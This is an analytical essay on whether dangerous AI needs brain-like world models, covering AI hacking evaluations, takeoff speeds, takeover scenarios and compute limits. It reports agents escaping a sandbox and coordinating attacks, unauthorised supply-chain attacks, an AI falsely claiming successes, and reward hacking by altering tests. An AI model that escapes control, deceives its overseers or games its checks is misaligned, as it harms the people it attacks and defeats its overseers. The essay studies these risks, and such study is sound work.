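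The test left out the hardest thing to predict, which is how a human defender will respond. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching, that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that its safeguards were off. A defender who notices an intruder can change the network or disconnect part of it, so the attacker has to predict a person as well as a computer. But real defenders are often slow. The security company Mandiant found that in 2024 the median time between a break-in and its discovery was 11 days, much longer than the 15 hours GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed. The comparison is rough, because an AI working quickly might be easier to detect than a careful human intruder.

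Results on real software are less one-sided. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of the challenges rated Hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither solved any in the top category, Elite. Even so, AISI thinks its own results support a "Critical" rating for both Astra models. Under OpenAI's own rules, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

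This kind of attacker can do large-scale harm without a long plan, by repeating a short one. At $168 a run, a million dollars would pay for about 6,000 runs like the ones AISI measured. Nobody knows how many real networks would be compromised as Zero Energy was, but it has become hard to argue that current AI predicts too poorly to pose this danger.

### Help for people who mean harm

A person who uses AI as a tool can do most of the predicting. A spy agency knows which ministry it wants to read about, whom it can bribe and what will happen if the victim finds out.

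In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude against about thirty organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and people stepped in at only a handful of decision points. Claude also falsely claimed some successes, but a human operator could check these claims. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls this the first large-scale espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. It also mentions reports that suspected Chinese actors used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026.

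Other kinds of misuse are harder to assess. In *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, Millar (2026) summarises a report that Anthropic published in September on people who got round its safeguards. They used its models for cyberattacks, misinformation, mass surveillance and weapons development. Millar writes that they often succeeded, but does not specify which of these uses succeeded.

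Someone who wants to make a weapon has to get it to work in a laboratory or workshop. An AI that predicts physical processes badly may give bad advice, and an unskilled user may not notice. Poor world models could therefore offer some protection against this kind of misuse, although they offer little against spying and fraud.

### Agents inside the organisations that run them

An AI agent working inside a company may already have passwords, files and permission to run programs. It can then do damage without breaking in, if it predicts well how the company's software will behave. To avoid getting caught, it must also predict what the people and programs monitoring it will detect.

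In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had lost control of agents it was running in a secure test environment. They escaped and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Millar, the agents had coordinated over several months and called themselves a "collective". OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, was not involved, so the agents were presumably weaker than the two models that solved Zero Energy.

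In September, OpenAI said it had found other breaches by its models, and Google said Gemini had hacked three companies' systems in May without recognising that it had done so. The same month, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI has also published a report on an agent's unauthorised behaviour during one of AISI's routine tests.

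The Gemini case weakens the argument that an AI needs a richer world model to be dangerous. A model that doesn't know it is attacking a real company has a poor picture of its own situation, and a better picture might have prevented the harm. The July incident is different, because agents need a fairly good picture of a test environment to sustain a joint effort to escape it.

### Are such incidents just bad engineering?

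LeCun thinks dangerous AI needs richer world models than today's systems have. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the incidents were "totally preventable", and he blamed poor oversight and system design. He said the agents' sandboxes, which are supposed to be sealed-off environments for running programs safely, were "leaky and horribly designed", and that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do". He isn't at all worried that AI will wipe out humanity.

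The evidence supports him on the bad engineering. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed top executives about poor monitoring of the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to get the models out on time. Marcus also thinks the agents did what OpenAI had programmed them to do. But he concludes that OpenAI should replace its management, and that the board should be liable if it does nothing.

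Harm still counts when it could easily have been prevented. If a simple valve would have stopped an explosion at a plant, the plant still wasn't safe. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, argued when he left that AI companies should run like nuclear plants. A reactor has no world model and no aims, but it can still cause a disaster if its operators are careless.

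LeCun's confidence also depends on defenders staying ahead. Experts spent five months securing Zero Energy, and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it within a day in a typical run. A sandbox should be easier to secure than a company network, because it doesn't have to give hundreds of employees access. But if models keep improving at this rate, a sandbox that is good enough for one generation may be too weak for the next.

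His remark that the agents did what people asked is also doubtful, unless he means "asked" very broadly. Nobody at OpenAI asked for an attack on Hugging Face. The company presumably gave its agents tasks and scored the results, and the agents pursued the score in a way nobody wanted.

### Taking control and keeping it

The argument for richer world models is much stronger for a lasting seizure of control. In Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training language models on people's preferences, defined such a takeover. He said AI systems with their own goals would "call the shots", and anyone who tried to stop them, even the US president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*).

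To do this, an AI would have to spend years anticipating the actions of governments, armies, companies and other AI systems, many of which would change their behaviour once they understood the threat. No AI system has shown anything close to this ability. Patel sets a useful standard in his conversation with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (Patel, 2026, *Ryan Greenblatt*). He asks whether an AI could enter Texas politics in the 1940s and outmanoeuvre Lyndon Johnson, or join the chip maker TSMC and learn to improve its manufacturing.

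The Spanish conquest of Mexico suggests that the predictions needn't be accurate at the start. When Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, he knew almost nothing about the Aztec Empire. He learned about its politics as he went, through an interpreter, Malintzin. Within two years he had destroyed the empire, with the help of smallpox and tens of thousands of local allies who had their own reasons to fight. People who want power can also gather money and allies, which are useful whatever happens, without predicting exactly how they will use them.

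The example weakens the second premise but suggests a better one, that a would-be conqueror must correct bad predictions faster than the other side can exploit them. That ability is closer to the kind of learning Byrnes thinks language models lack. If he is right, current AI lacks something a takeover would require, even though it has far more information about politics than Cortés did.

Training might supply this ability indirectly. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra asks how well training in games and simulations carries over to "surviving in the wild, making money, and avoiding being shut down". She says this is hard to test because outsiders don't know what a model has practised. Greenblatt expects more carry-over than Patel does, and thinks AI will fully automate AI research in about 2031 and beat people at every job, including ones it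 has to learn from scratch, in about 2033.

Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) summarises a discussion of AI that excels in the laboratory but not in the real world. Tom Davidson, one of the speakers, agrees with Patel that this weakness wouldn't stop AI from rapidly improving itself. If they are right, AI's lack of a good model of politics would protect people only until automated research produced a system that could learn one.

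### Christiano's warning

Christiano told his Toronto audience that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He puts that risk at about 50% if developers go as fast as they can. In an interview a few days later (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than 1%, and well above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. In that case, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three.

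He puts the risk of takeover above 10% and the chance of superintelligence at one in three. If only a superintelligence could take over, his estimates imply that one built in that rush would have at least a 30% chance of taking control.

None of this depends on a new mechanism. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) reports Christiano's concern that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. For example, when the score depends on a program passing a set of tests, the best way to pass is usually to write a good program. But a model may also find that it can pass by writing a program that handles only the tested cases, or by changing the tests, and training will reinforce that too.

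People can correct such tricks when they notice them, but correcting only those also rewards tricks that are harder to notice. The more a model understands about its graders, the more of these harder-to-notice tricks it can find. If a model controlled the computer that records its scores, it could always give itself full marks, and people who wanted to change the scores or switch it off would be in its way.

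Better world models therefore play a part in Christiano's account, but he expects AI developers to get them without a discovery about the brain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that his main short-term worry is that AI development will be automated. Christiano also explains in the interview why a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still have abilities that people would have little chance of competing with or controlling.

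Developers already know about the problem of gamed scores, and the July incident makes it easier to take seriously. Patel describes the incident as reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that developers didn't intend. But he and Greenblatt debated at length whether that kind of behaviour would grow into an attempt to take over the world. An agent that cheats on one task may have no further goal once the task is over. A takeover would require many agents to pursue a shared goal for a long time. The reported "collective" hints that agents can cooperate against their operators' wishes, but it does not prove that they would do so on that scale.

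Christiano's figures are personal judgements, though they should carry some weight because he has led safety work at OpenAI and for the US government. But a reader who thinks superintelligence is ten years away could accept everything he says about training and still put the risk over the next year close to zero.

### Byrnes's argument about ruthless aims

Byrnes thinks the missing mechanism matters partly because it would change what an AI tries to do. In *Foom & Doom 1* he predicts that the next AI paradigm will be far more prone to scheming and deception than language models are. He bases this on his view that an AI can learn to choose its actions only by imitating people or by selecting whatever has the best consequences.

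A language model first learns by imitating human text. If people in that text usually apologise after a mistake, the model becomes likely to apologise too, whether or not this gains it anything. It picks up a good deal of ordinary decency this way, along with ordinary faults. An AI that had learned without imitating anyone would compare actions only by their predicted results. If its goal were to maximise a company's profit, it would reject lying to a customer only if it expected the lie to reduce profit. With a better world model, it could predict more accurately when it would get away with lying.

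People also choose plans by their consequences, but most aren't ruthless. Byrnes thinks this is because evolution gave them social drives, such as caring what others think, which make honesty and kindness feel rewarding. Nobody knows how to write such drives as code.

Byrnes raised this problem in a 2023 essay about LeCun's proposed agent, which plans with a world model and a built-in cost module. LeCun thinks engineers can design the costs so that the agent stays obedient and harmless. Byrnes replied that LeCun had not explained how to design such costs, and that the obvious attempts would produce an agent that doesn't care about people at all. They disagree about danger mainly because LeCun considers this an ordinary engineering problem, while Byrnes considers it unsolved and very hard.

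Developers could add imitation to a brain-like AI, which might keep it behaving decently, but Byrnes expects the influence of imitation to fade. An AI working out a field of science that no human knows has nobody to imitate, and in the long run he expects consequences to determine practically everything it does.

A commenter disputed this, arguing that people learn new things in light of their existing values, and that this often strengthens those values. Someone who sets out to help patients may become a far more effective surgeon without caring less about patients. An AI could likewise check its conduct against its existing character as it learned. The commenter also suggested alternating new learning with further character training, in which a model practises behaving according to a written description of a good character.

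Byrnes called the last idea interesting but thought it would fail. He argued that character training works because of what the model learned from human text. If everyone who ever wrote "I'm going to be honest" had then told a lie, training a model on a promise of honesty would produce a liar. As continual learning changes the weights, the model moves away from what it learned from human text, so there is less reason to expect the method to work. A separate judge with fixed weights would avoid this problem, but a powerful learner would eventually find ways to fool it. If developers let the judge's feedback make only small changes, those changes would eventually be too weak to pull the model back.

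His example shows that character training depends on what words mean to the model, but not that learning new science would change those meanings. A person can study quantum field theory for twenty years without becoming confused about honesty. Byrnes could answer that people have social drives that keep them steady, and that trial-and-error training directly pushes a model toward dishonesty whenever lying is rewarded. Byrnes acknowledged that nobody has built the system they were both speculating about, and he doubts anyone could build it from language models.

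The commenter also questioned the choice between imitation and consequences, because people learn a lot from being surprised. Byrnes replied that surprise changes what someone believes but not what they want. This seems right, and it explains how he can worry about planners without thinking that a world model is dangerous in itself. For example, a system that only predicted the weather could have an excellent world model and no aims.

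Developers can test part of his argument now, because reinforcement learning already trains language models on the consequences of their actions. If he is right, models should become more ruthless as this training increases relative to imitation. AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra attacks supply chains without permission more often than its predecessors is weak evidence for this, since the models differ in many other ways and a more capable model has more opportunities to misbehave. Developers could test the prediction properly by giving copies of one model different amounts of reinforcement learning on the same tasks and comparing how often they cheat or deceive.

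If the copies with the most training did behave worst, Byrnes's reasoning would apply to language models too, and the danger could come before brain-like AI. He partly anticipates this in *Foom & Doom 1*, where he remarks that pessimists about language models may expect future versions to become dangerous for the same reasons he expects the next paradigm to be.

### Could an AI do without people?

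An AI that killed everyone would soon lose its electricity. People run the power stations, repair the cables and make the chips, so an AI with long-term goals has a strong reason to keep them alive. A machine for printing the most advanced chips has about 100,000 parts, and the firms that use these machines rely on skills their engineers have never fully written down. To do all this work without people, an AI would need a far richer model of the physical world than any current system has.

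Byrnes thinks AI could manage without people soon after it matches them in general ability. He expects there to be enough chips by then to run hundreds of millions of such AIs, which could rebuild industry step by step after very little preparation. The argument relies on his view that a brain-like AI would learn to operate an unfamiliar robot in a few hours, as a person can. Without that ability, the AIs would have to make new chips before the old ones wore out, using robots that still do household chores poorly.

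Robots may improve quickly. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), even Ege Erdil, who expects full automation to take until about 2040, predicts that by next year AI will control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Maintaining a chip factory is much harder than folding laundry. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other researcher in the debate, has suggested elsewhere that superintelligent AI could control today's robots directly from a data centre, or coach unskilled workers through construction jobs over their phones.

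By relying on coached workers, an AI could take control long before it could do without people. Dictators pay, persuade or threaten other people to run power stations for them, and an AI could do the same if it understood people well enough. In that case it would need the social part of a rich world model much sooner than the physical part. Extinction might come decades later, once robots had made people unnecessary, or not at all.

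An AI's dependence on people protects them only if the AI understands that it needs them. An AI that wrongly believed it could run the chip factories alone might kill everyone, and would then destroy itself too.

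## If the mechanism exists, how suddenly would dangerous AI follow?

People would have a better chance of controlling such an AI if they had spent years working with weaker versions of it. Byrnes doubts they will have that time. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he expects a small group to go from an obscure research system to superintelligence in two years or less, in a world much like today's. Because he expects brain-like AI to pursue its aims ruthlessly, he thinks it would become dangerous just as suddenly.

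He guesses that somebody will find the new method between 2030 and 2050, but he puts little weight on those dates. His main claim is about the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from modest abilities to ones far beyond those of humans.

### A small team with a few chips

Byrnes thinks an AI with human-level ability could run at human speed on about one gaming graphics card, and that developers could even train it from scratch on one. He bases this estimate on his views about which calculations the brain performs. OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, and he expects training brain-like AI to take a thousandth as many, about 2 × 10²².

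Training on a single card might take many months, so he expects researchers to use about ten of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. Each can do up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so ten would finish in just over three weeks. A commenter put the cost of 3 × 10²³ operations at about $200,000 in 2025. At that price, the training would cost around $13,000.

He also thinks that once such a system does something impressive that language models can't, its developers will need only 0 to 30 more person-years of research to reach superintelligence. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years. He says *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, assumes millions of person-years for the same progress.

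Byrnes thinks researchers might work for decades before the method did anything impressive. Few people would notice, because the researchers' toy models would be much less useful than language models. By the time the method did something impressive, little work would remain, so he expects superintelligence to follow within two years. At the low end, a single training run might take the system from unimpressive to superintelligent within a week.

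His estimate of the remaining research depends on a contrast with imitation learning. Language models quickly acquire useful abilities by copying people, but he thinks copying gets them little further than what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself from the start. He thinks anything that could stop it short of superintelligence would also have stopped it from reaching human level. Once it reached that level, its developers could add neurons, run it faster, make it more curious or combine what many copies had learned. If they got stuck on a detail, they could consult some 100,000 papers about the brain.

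Eliezer Yudkowsky has traditionally emphasised AI that improves its own design. Byrnes thinks such self-improvement could shorten the takeoff, but he also thinks an AI good enough at research to improve itself would already have made the most important jump.

### What AlphaZero suggests

Byrnes compares brain-like AI to AlphaZero, which began with random moves and became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself. Building a program that could learn to play as well as a skilled human through self-play took a lot of work. Making it far better than any human then took more training but very little extra research.

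Ryan Greenblatt, in a long comment on the article, looked at the training record of AlphaGo Zero, a close relative. After 15 hours it had a rating of about 2400, roughly that of the thousandth-best human player. After 40 hours it had reached about 4000, somewhat better than the best. Under this rating system,

weaker player's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(rating difference / 400))

so the 15-hour version would win only about one game in 10,000 against the 40-hour version.

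Greenblatt thinks this makes the climb look too easy, partly because the final, larger version seems to have needed more computation to pass the same levels. He estimates that going from a skilled human's level to far above the best human's would take 30 to 300 times as much computation. A small company could buy 300 gaming cards if the skilled version needed only one, but if it needed a large data centre, building 299 more would take years. The analogy therefore supports a sudden takeoff only if Byrnes is also right about how little hardware the method needs.

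Progress in game-playing as a whole was much slower. A chess program first won a tournament game against a person in 1967, but no program beat the world champion in a match until 1997. Byrnes answers by comparing today's language models to the older Go programs, which were already fairly good, and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt points out that this comparison implies language models will do a substantial share of human work before anything overtakes them. Superintelligence would then arrive in a world that had already changed a great deal. Events since then fit Greenblatt's version better, at least in software.

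AlphaZero also had unusually good conditions for learning. It could play millions of games at no risk, and the rules gave a clear result for each one. An AI learning to run a factory would get slower and less certain feedback, and its mistakes would cost money.

Byrnes replies that superintelligence means being able to figure things out, not knowing everything already. He argues that an AI that had never read about cryptocurrency could spend a day on it, which might feel to the AI like months or years, and end up understanding it better than the experts. This is plausible for subjects that an AI can learn by reading and writing code, but less plausible for biology, where cells take just as long to grow however fast the experimenter thinks.

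### Why hasn't somebody found it already?

Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely advance in a sudden leap that people could have made years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions.

Suitcases are a poor comparison, because few people were trying to improve them, while thousands of well-paid researchers want a better learning algorithm. The nuclear example is better, because no amount of money would have produced a reactor in 1930, when nobody knew that uranium atoms can split. Physicists discovered this at the end of 1938 and had a self-sustaining chain reaction four years later. AI researchers could also be missing an essential fact, though this only shows that Byrnes's scenario is possible.

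Another commenter argued that researchers have already found the mechanism, and that it is deep learning. The commenter quoted Beren Millidge's view that AI models "have basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex", noted that several alternatives to the Transformer match it but don't do much better, and concluded that most gains come from scale. But these alternatives also learn by backpropagation, so a limit of backpropagation would hold them back as much as the Transformer.

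### Would weaker versions come first?

In a 2018 essay, Paul Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that will change the world almost as much. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Output takes about 23 years to double at 3% annual growth, and doubling it in four years would require about 19%, which everyone would notice. The economist Robin Hanson had defended gradual change against Yudkowsky in 2008. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander describes Christiano as Hanson's successor.

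Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about the essay. Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI would come first, but denied that it would have nearly as much effect. He pointed out that the first nuclear reactor was almost able to sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did. Near that point, a small change in the reactor makes an enormous difference to its output. If each neutron leads on average to 0.95 more, one neutron produces a total of about 20 before the reaction dies out, but at 1.05 the reaction keeps growing.

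His other example was chimpanzees, which he said have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but nowhere near 10% of the human effect on the world. Christiano's essay had already offered an explanation for this gap. Evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers will try to make every AI useful, so even a chimpanzee-level system would be quite useful to them.

Yudkowsky replied that a small change to a design can produce a huge range of new abilities at once, as a few extra genes did in humans. This is a fair point about brains, but if accumulated culture accounts for much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, as Pope argues, the example is weaker evidence that an AI's abilities would suddenly jump.

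Christiano's reasoning also applies to brain-like AI. Byrnes expects such an AI to far surpass people once it reaches human level, because it could run faster, be copied and be made larger. But developers could use the same advantages earlier to make up for its defects, for instance by running a thousand copies of a mediocre researcher. Byrnes answers that progress would be gradual only if some defect let the AI do impressive things but kept it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. He can't see what that defect would be.

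Greenblatt suggests that the first AI with the mechanism might be computationally inefficient, needing 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime. If a lifetime is 3 × 10²³ operations, that comes to 3 × 10²⁶ operations, or about $200 million at 2025 prices. A leading AI company could pay this, but a few people in a basement couldn't. He expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

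This is a good answer, because early versions of new technologies are often expensive and wasteful. Byrnes thinks researchers will have made the method efficient while it is still a toy, since speeding up a program is easier than waiting a year for it to finish. But if the method showed promise, a rich company might prefer to spend the $200 million right away.

One commenter further objected that evolution can only keep changes that are useful when they appear, so the brain's method must consist of many parts, perhaps 20, each of which made animals a little smarter. On this view, researchers who had found half the parts would have something that partly worked. Someone else replied that the modern steam engine also developed step by step, but a person who copies one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes answered that half a brain-like AI might work,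 but not well enough to do anything that language models can't.

Greenblatt also expects developers to combine an early version with imitation learning, which would make it useful sooner and the takeoff smoother. Byrnes thinks imitation would get in the way, because a person who automatically repeats what she hears someone else say in the same situation understands less than one who asks for an explanation. Greenblatt replied that people do learn from what others say and do, whether or not that is called imitation, and that an AI could do this with far more data. Both could be right, because developers could first train a system on human text and then stop it from copying.

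Greenblatt puts the chance of the most extreme scenario at about 3%. In that scenario, a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has powerful AI. The 3% doesn't cover Byrnes's whole view, which allows up to two years. Greenblatt gives a 10% chance that a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary progress will come before AI can fully automate AI research.

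He thinks the enormous investment in AI is about two-to-one evidence against a sudden takeoff, because Christiano's view predicted it and Yudkowsky's didn't. Someone who had considered the two views equally likely should therefore give a sudden takeoff a one-third probability. But someone who had been 95% sure of one should still be about 90% sure, so this evidence is too weak to settle the argument.

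### What if language models find the mechanism?

Researchers who expect language models to reach superintelligence have a simpler objection, that no other method will have time to catch up. Byrnes disagrees that language models will reach superintelligence, and expects the answer to become clear fairly soon.

Others accept that a new method is necessary but expect language models to discover it. Byrnes predicted in 2025 that language models would help only as other research tools do, such as Google or a good programming environment. That prediction looks much weaker now, because over the following year AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and completed nearly half of the research tasks that OpenAI's staff gave it in one category. Byrnes added that he wasn't sure he would care if he was wrong, since he mainly worries about what happens after the discovery.

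But it matters who makes the discovery. If thousands of AI agents at a leading company found the method, the company could immediately try it on far more than ten chips. The takeoff might then be even faster than Byrnes expects, but it would happen somewhere governments already watch.

### How quickly could a new superintelligence act?

An AI could become superintelligent in a week and still need years to gain control. One commenter argued that it would depend on people and their industries for a long time unless it could invent a technology that replaced long supply chains. Byrnes answered that within days or weeks it could steal money, break into most of the world's computers and then get people to help it by hiring, bribing, tricking or threatening them.

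He also cited Joseph Stalin, who gained control of the Soviet Union with only human intelligence. The commenter replied that Stalin was patient, already held a powerful post and took over a state that other people had built. Stalin became the Communist Party's general secretary in 1922 and had defeated his main rivals by about 1929. An AI might move faster, but the example fits a takeover over years better than one over weeks.

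### Does needing a new paradigm buy time?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published in May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that dangerous AI may be close enough to worry about even if language models lack something essential. Researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017, nine years earlier. If AI needs one more advance of that size, he estimates a 25% chance of getting it within three years and a 50% chance within nine.

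His figures come from a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law. Suppose an era lasts L years in total and T of them have passed. If today is equally likely to be any moment in the era, then T/L is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The era ends within t more years if L is at most T + t, which means that T/L is at least T/(T + t). The chance of this is

1 − T/(T + t) = t / (T + t)

With T = 9 and t = 3, the result is 3/12, or 25%. The table applies the rule to several advances on Alexander's list.

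| Last advance of the required size | Years since then | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 71% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 36% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 24% |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 8% |

The answer depends almost entirely on which advance one picks, and the rule can't be used to choose one. Byrnes says the brain's method is very different from anything in use, so it might belong in the bottom row.

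Today may also not be a random moment, because people tend to ask how long a paradigm will last while it is new and exciting. Asking early makes the rule predict the next advance too soon. In 1977, ten years after multi-layer networks, the rule would have given even odds of another advance of that size by 1987, but the next one on Alexander's list came in 2010.

The rule can also underestimate the chance of an advance. In 2009 it would have given only a 2% chance of one within a year. Alexander thinks its estimate is probably too low now, because the number of AI researchers has grown very fast and AI is starting to help them. Later advances may be harder to find, but he says that in most fields the growing number of researchers roughly cancels this out.

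The next advance as important as the Transformer might still not give AI the brain's mechanism. If AI needed two independent advances, each with a 25% chance of arriving within three years, the chance of having both by then would be about 6%. The rule also gives a one in ten chance that the next advance takes more than 81 years.

Alexander's conclusion doesn't depend on such exact numbers. Anyone who sees even a 10% chance of the necessary discovery within ten years has good reason to prepare for it. Byrnes makes the same point about his own forecast, noting that people plan 25 years ahead for retirement and climate change.

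Alexander thinks a new method might take less time to develop than the Transformer did. ChatGPT came out five years after the Transformer, but he says most of that time went into scaling up, and companies now have the data centres. He expects companies to stay with language models until these stop improving, then spend a few months trying other ideas and go on making progress at about the same rate. He and Byrnes agree that a missing mechanism could arrive soon, but Byrnes expects it to cause a leap, while Alexander expects it to continue the existing trend.

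### Limits on computing power

Many proposals for controlling AI rely on the fact that training a leading model takes an enormous data centre, which is hard to hide. One proposed international agreement would limit training runs to 10²⁴ operations, but Byrnes's brain-like AI would need about a fiftieth of that.

He expects tens of thousands of people and groups around the world to be able to train one once the method is known. To prevent this, governments would have to stop researchers from experimenting with small models and publishing the results, which he thinks is too unlikely to be worth discussing. He recalls that the United States once restricted exports of an algorithm, but it spread anyway and the restrictions turned out to be unconstitutional.

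The limit would be much more useful if Greenblatt is right. In his scenario, the first, inefficient version would need 300 times as much computation as the agreement allows, so researchers would have to make the method far more efficient without first seeing it work at full size.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives another reason to think such limits could work. Drawing on the study by Gundlach and colleagues, it reports that better algorithms made training language models about 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025, but that this gain depended on training runs growing as much as they did. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, the gain would have been only 155 times, and efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven.

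If future methods also work best at large scale, a limit on training runs would slow both the search for better algorithms and their use. Governments would then have less need to ban research. But a plan to slow algorithmic progress while letting training runs grow would probably fail, because larger runs would make better methods easier to notice. Forethought's example is *AI 2040*, which proposes increasing training runs from 10²⁶ operations to 10³² by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress.

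All of this evidence comes from language models, and Byrnes expects progress with a brain-like method to follow a different pattern. Nobody has built such a method, so a government has to choose between a trend measured on language models and one researcher's estimate for brain-like AI. A limit on large training runs could still reduce the danger from language models, even if it did nothing about brain-like AI.

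### Criticism that helps the wrong people

Byrnes also worries that if campaigners attack only language models, researchers who are trying to replace those models with something more powerful can present themselves as allies. He says almost everyone he can think of who does this work already describes it in terms that suggest safety, such as "controllability" or "robustness". He thinks they are mostly sincere but mistaken. LeCun's argument that world models will make AI safer as well as smarter would appeal to the same audience.

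He can imagine campaigners replying that they warned about future AI in general terms for decades, and that hardly anyone listened until they could point to chatbots people had used. This is a serious difficulty, but campaigners could use chatbots as their example and still demand that any replacement meet the same safety requirements.

### Preparing in advance

If takeoff is gradual, people can learn from weaker systems and use them to help make stronger ones safe. Byrnes doesn't expect that chance. He thinks inventing superintelligence would be simpler than helping much with safety research, so a brain-like AI that could do the second could easily do the first. Tests before release would also be less informative, because an AI that keeps learning might fail to understand something during the test and work it out a month later.

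Byrnes therefore wants researchers to develop safety methods and secure test environments while brain-like AI still looks irrelevant, and he studies the brain for this purpose. But explaining in detail why he thinks the method is simple and cheap might help somebody build it. Greenblatt wondered whether Byrnes was holding back some of his arguments for that reason. If so, others would find his estimates hard to check.
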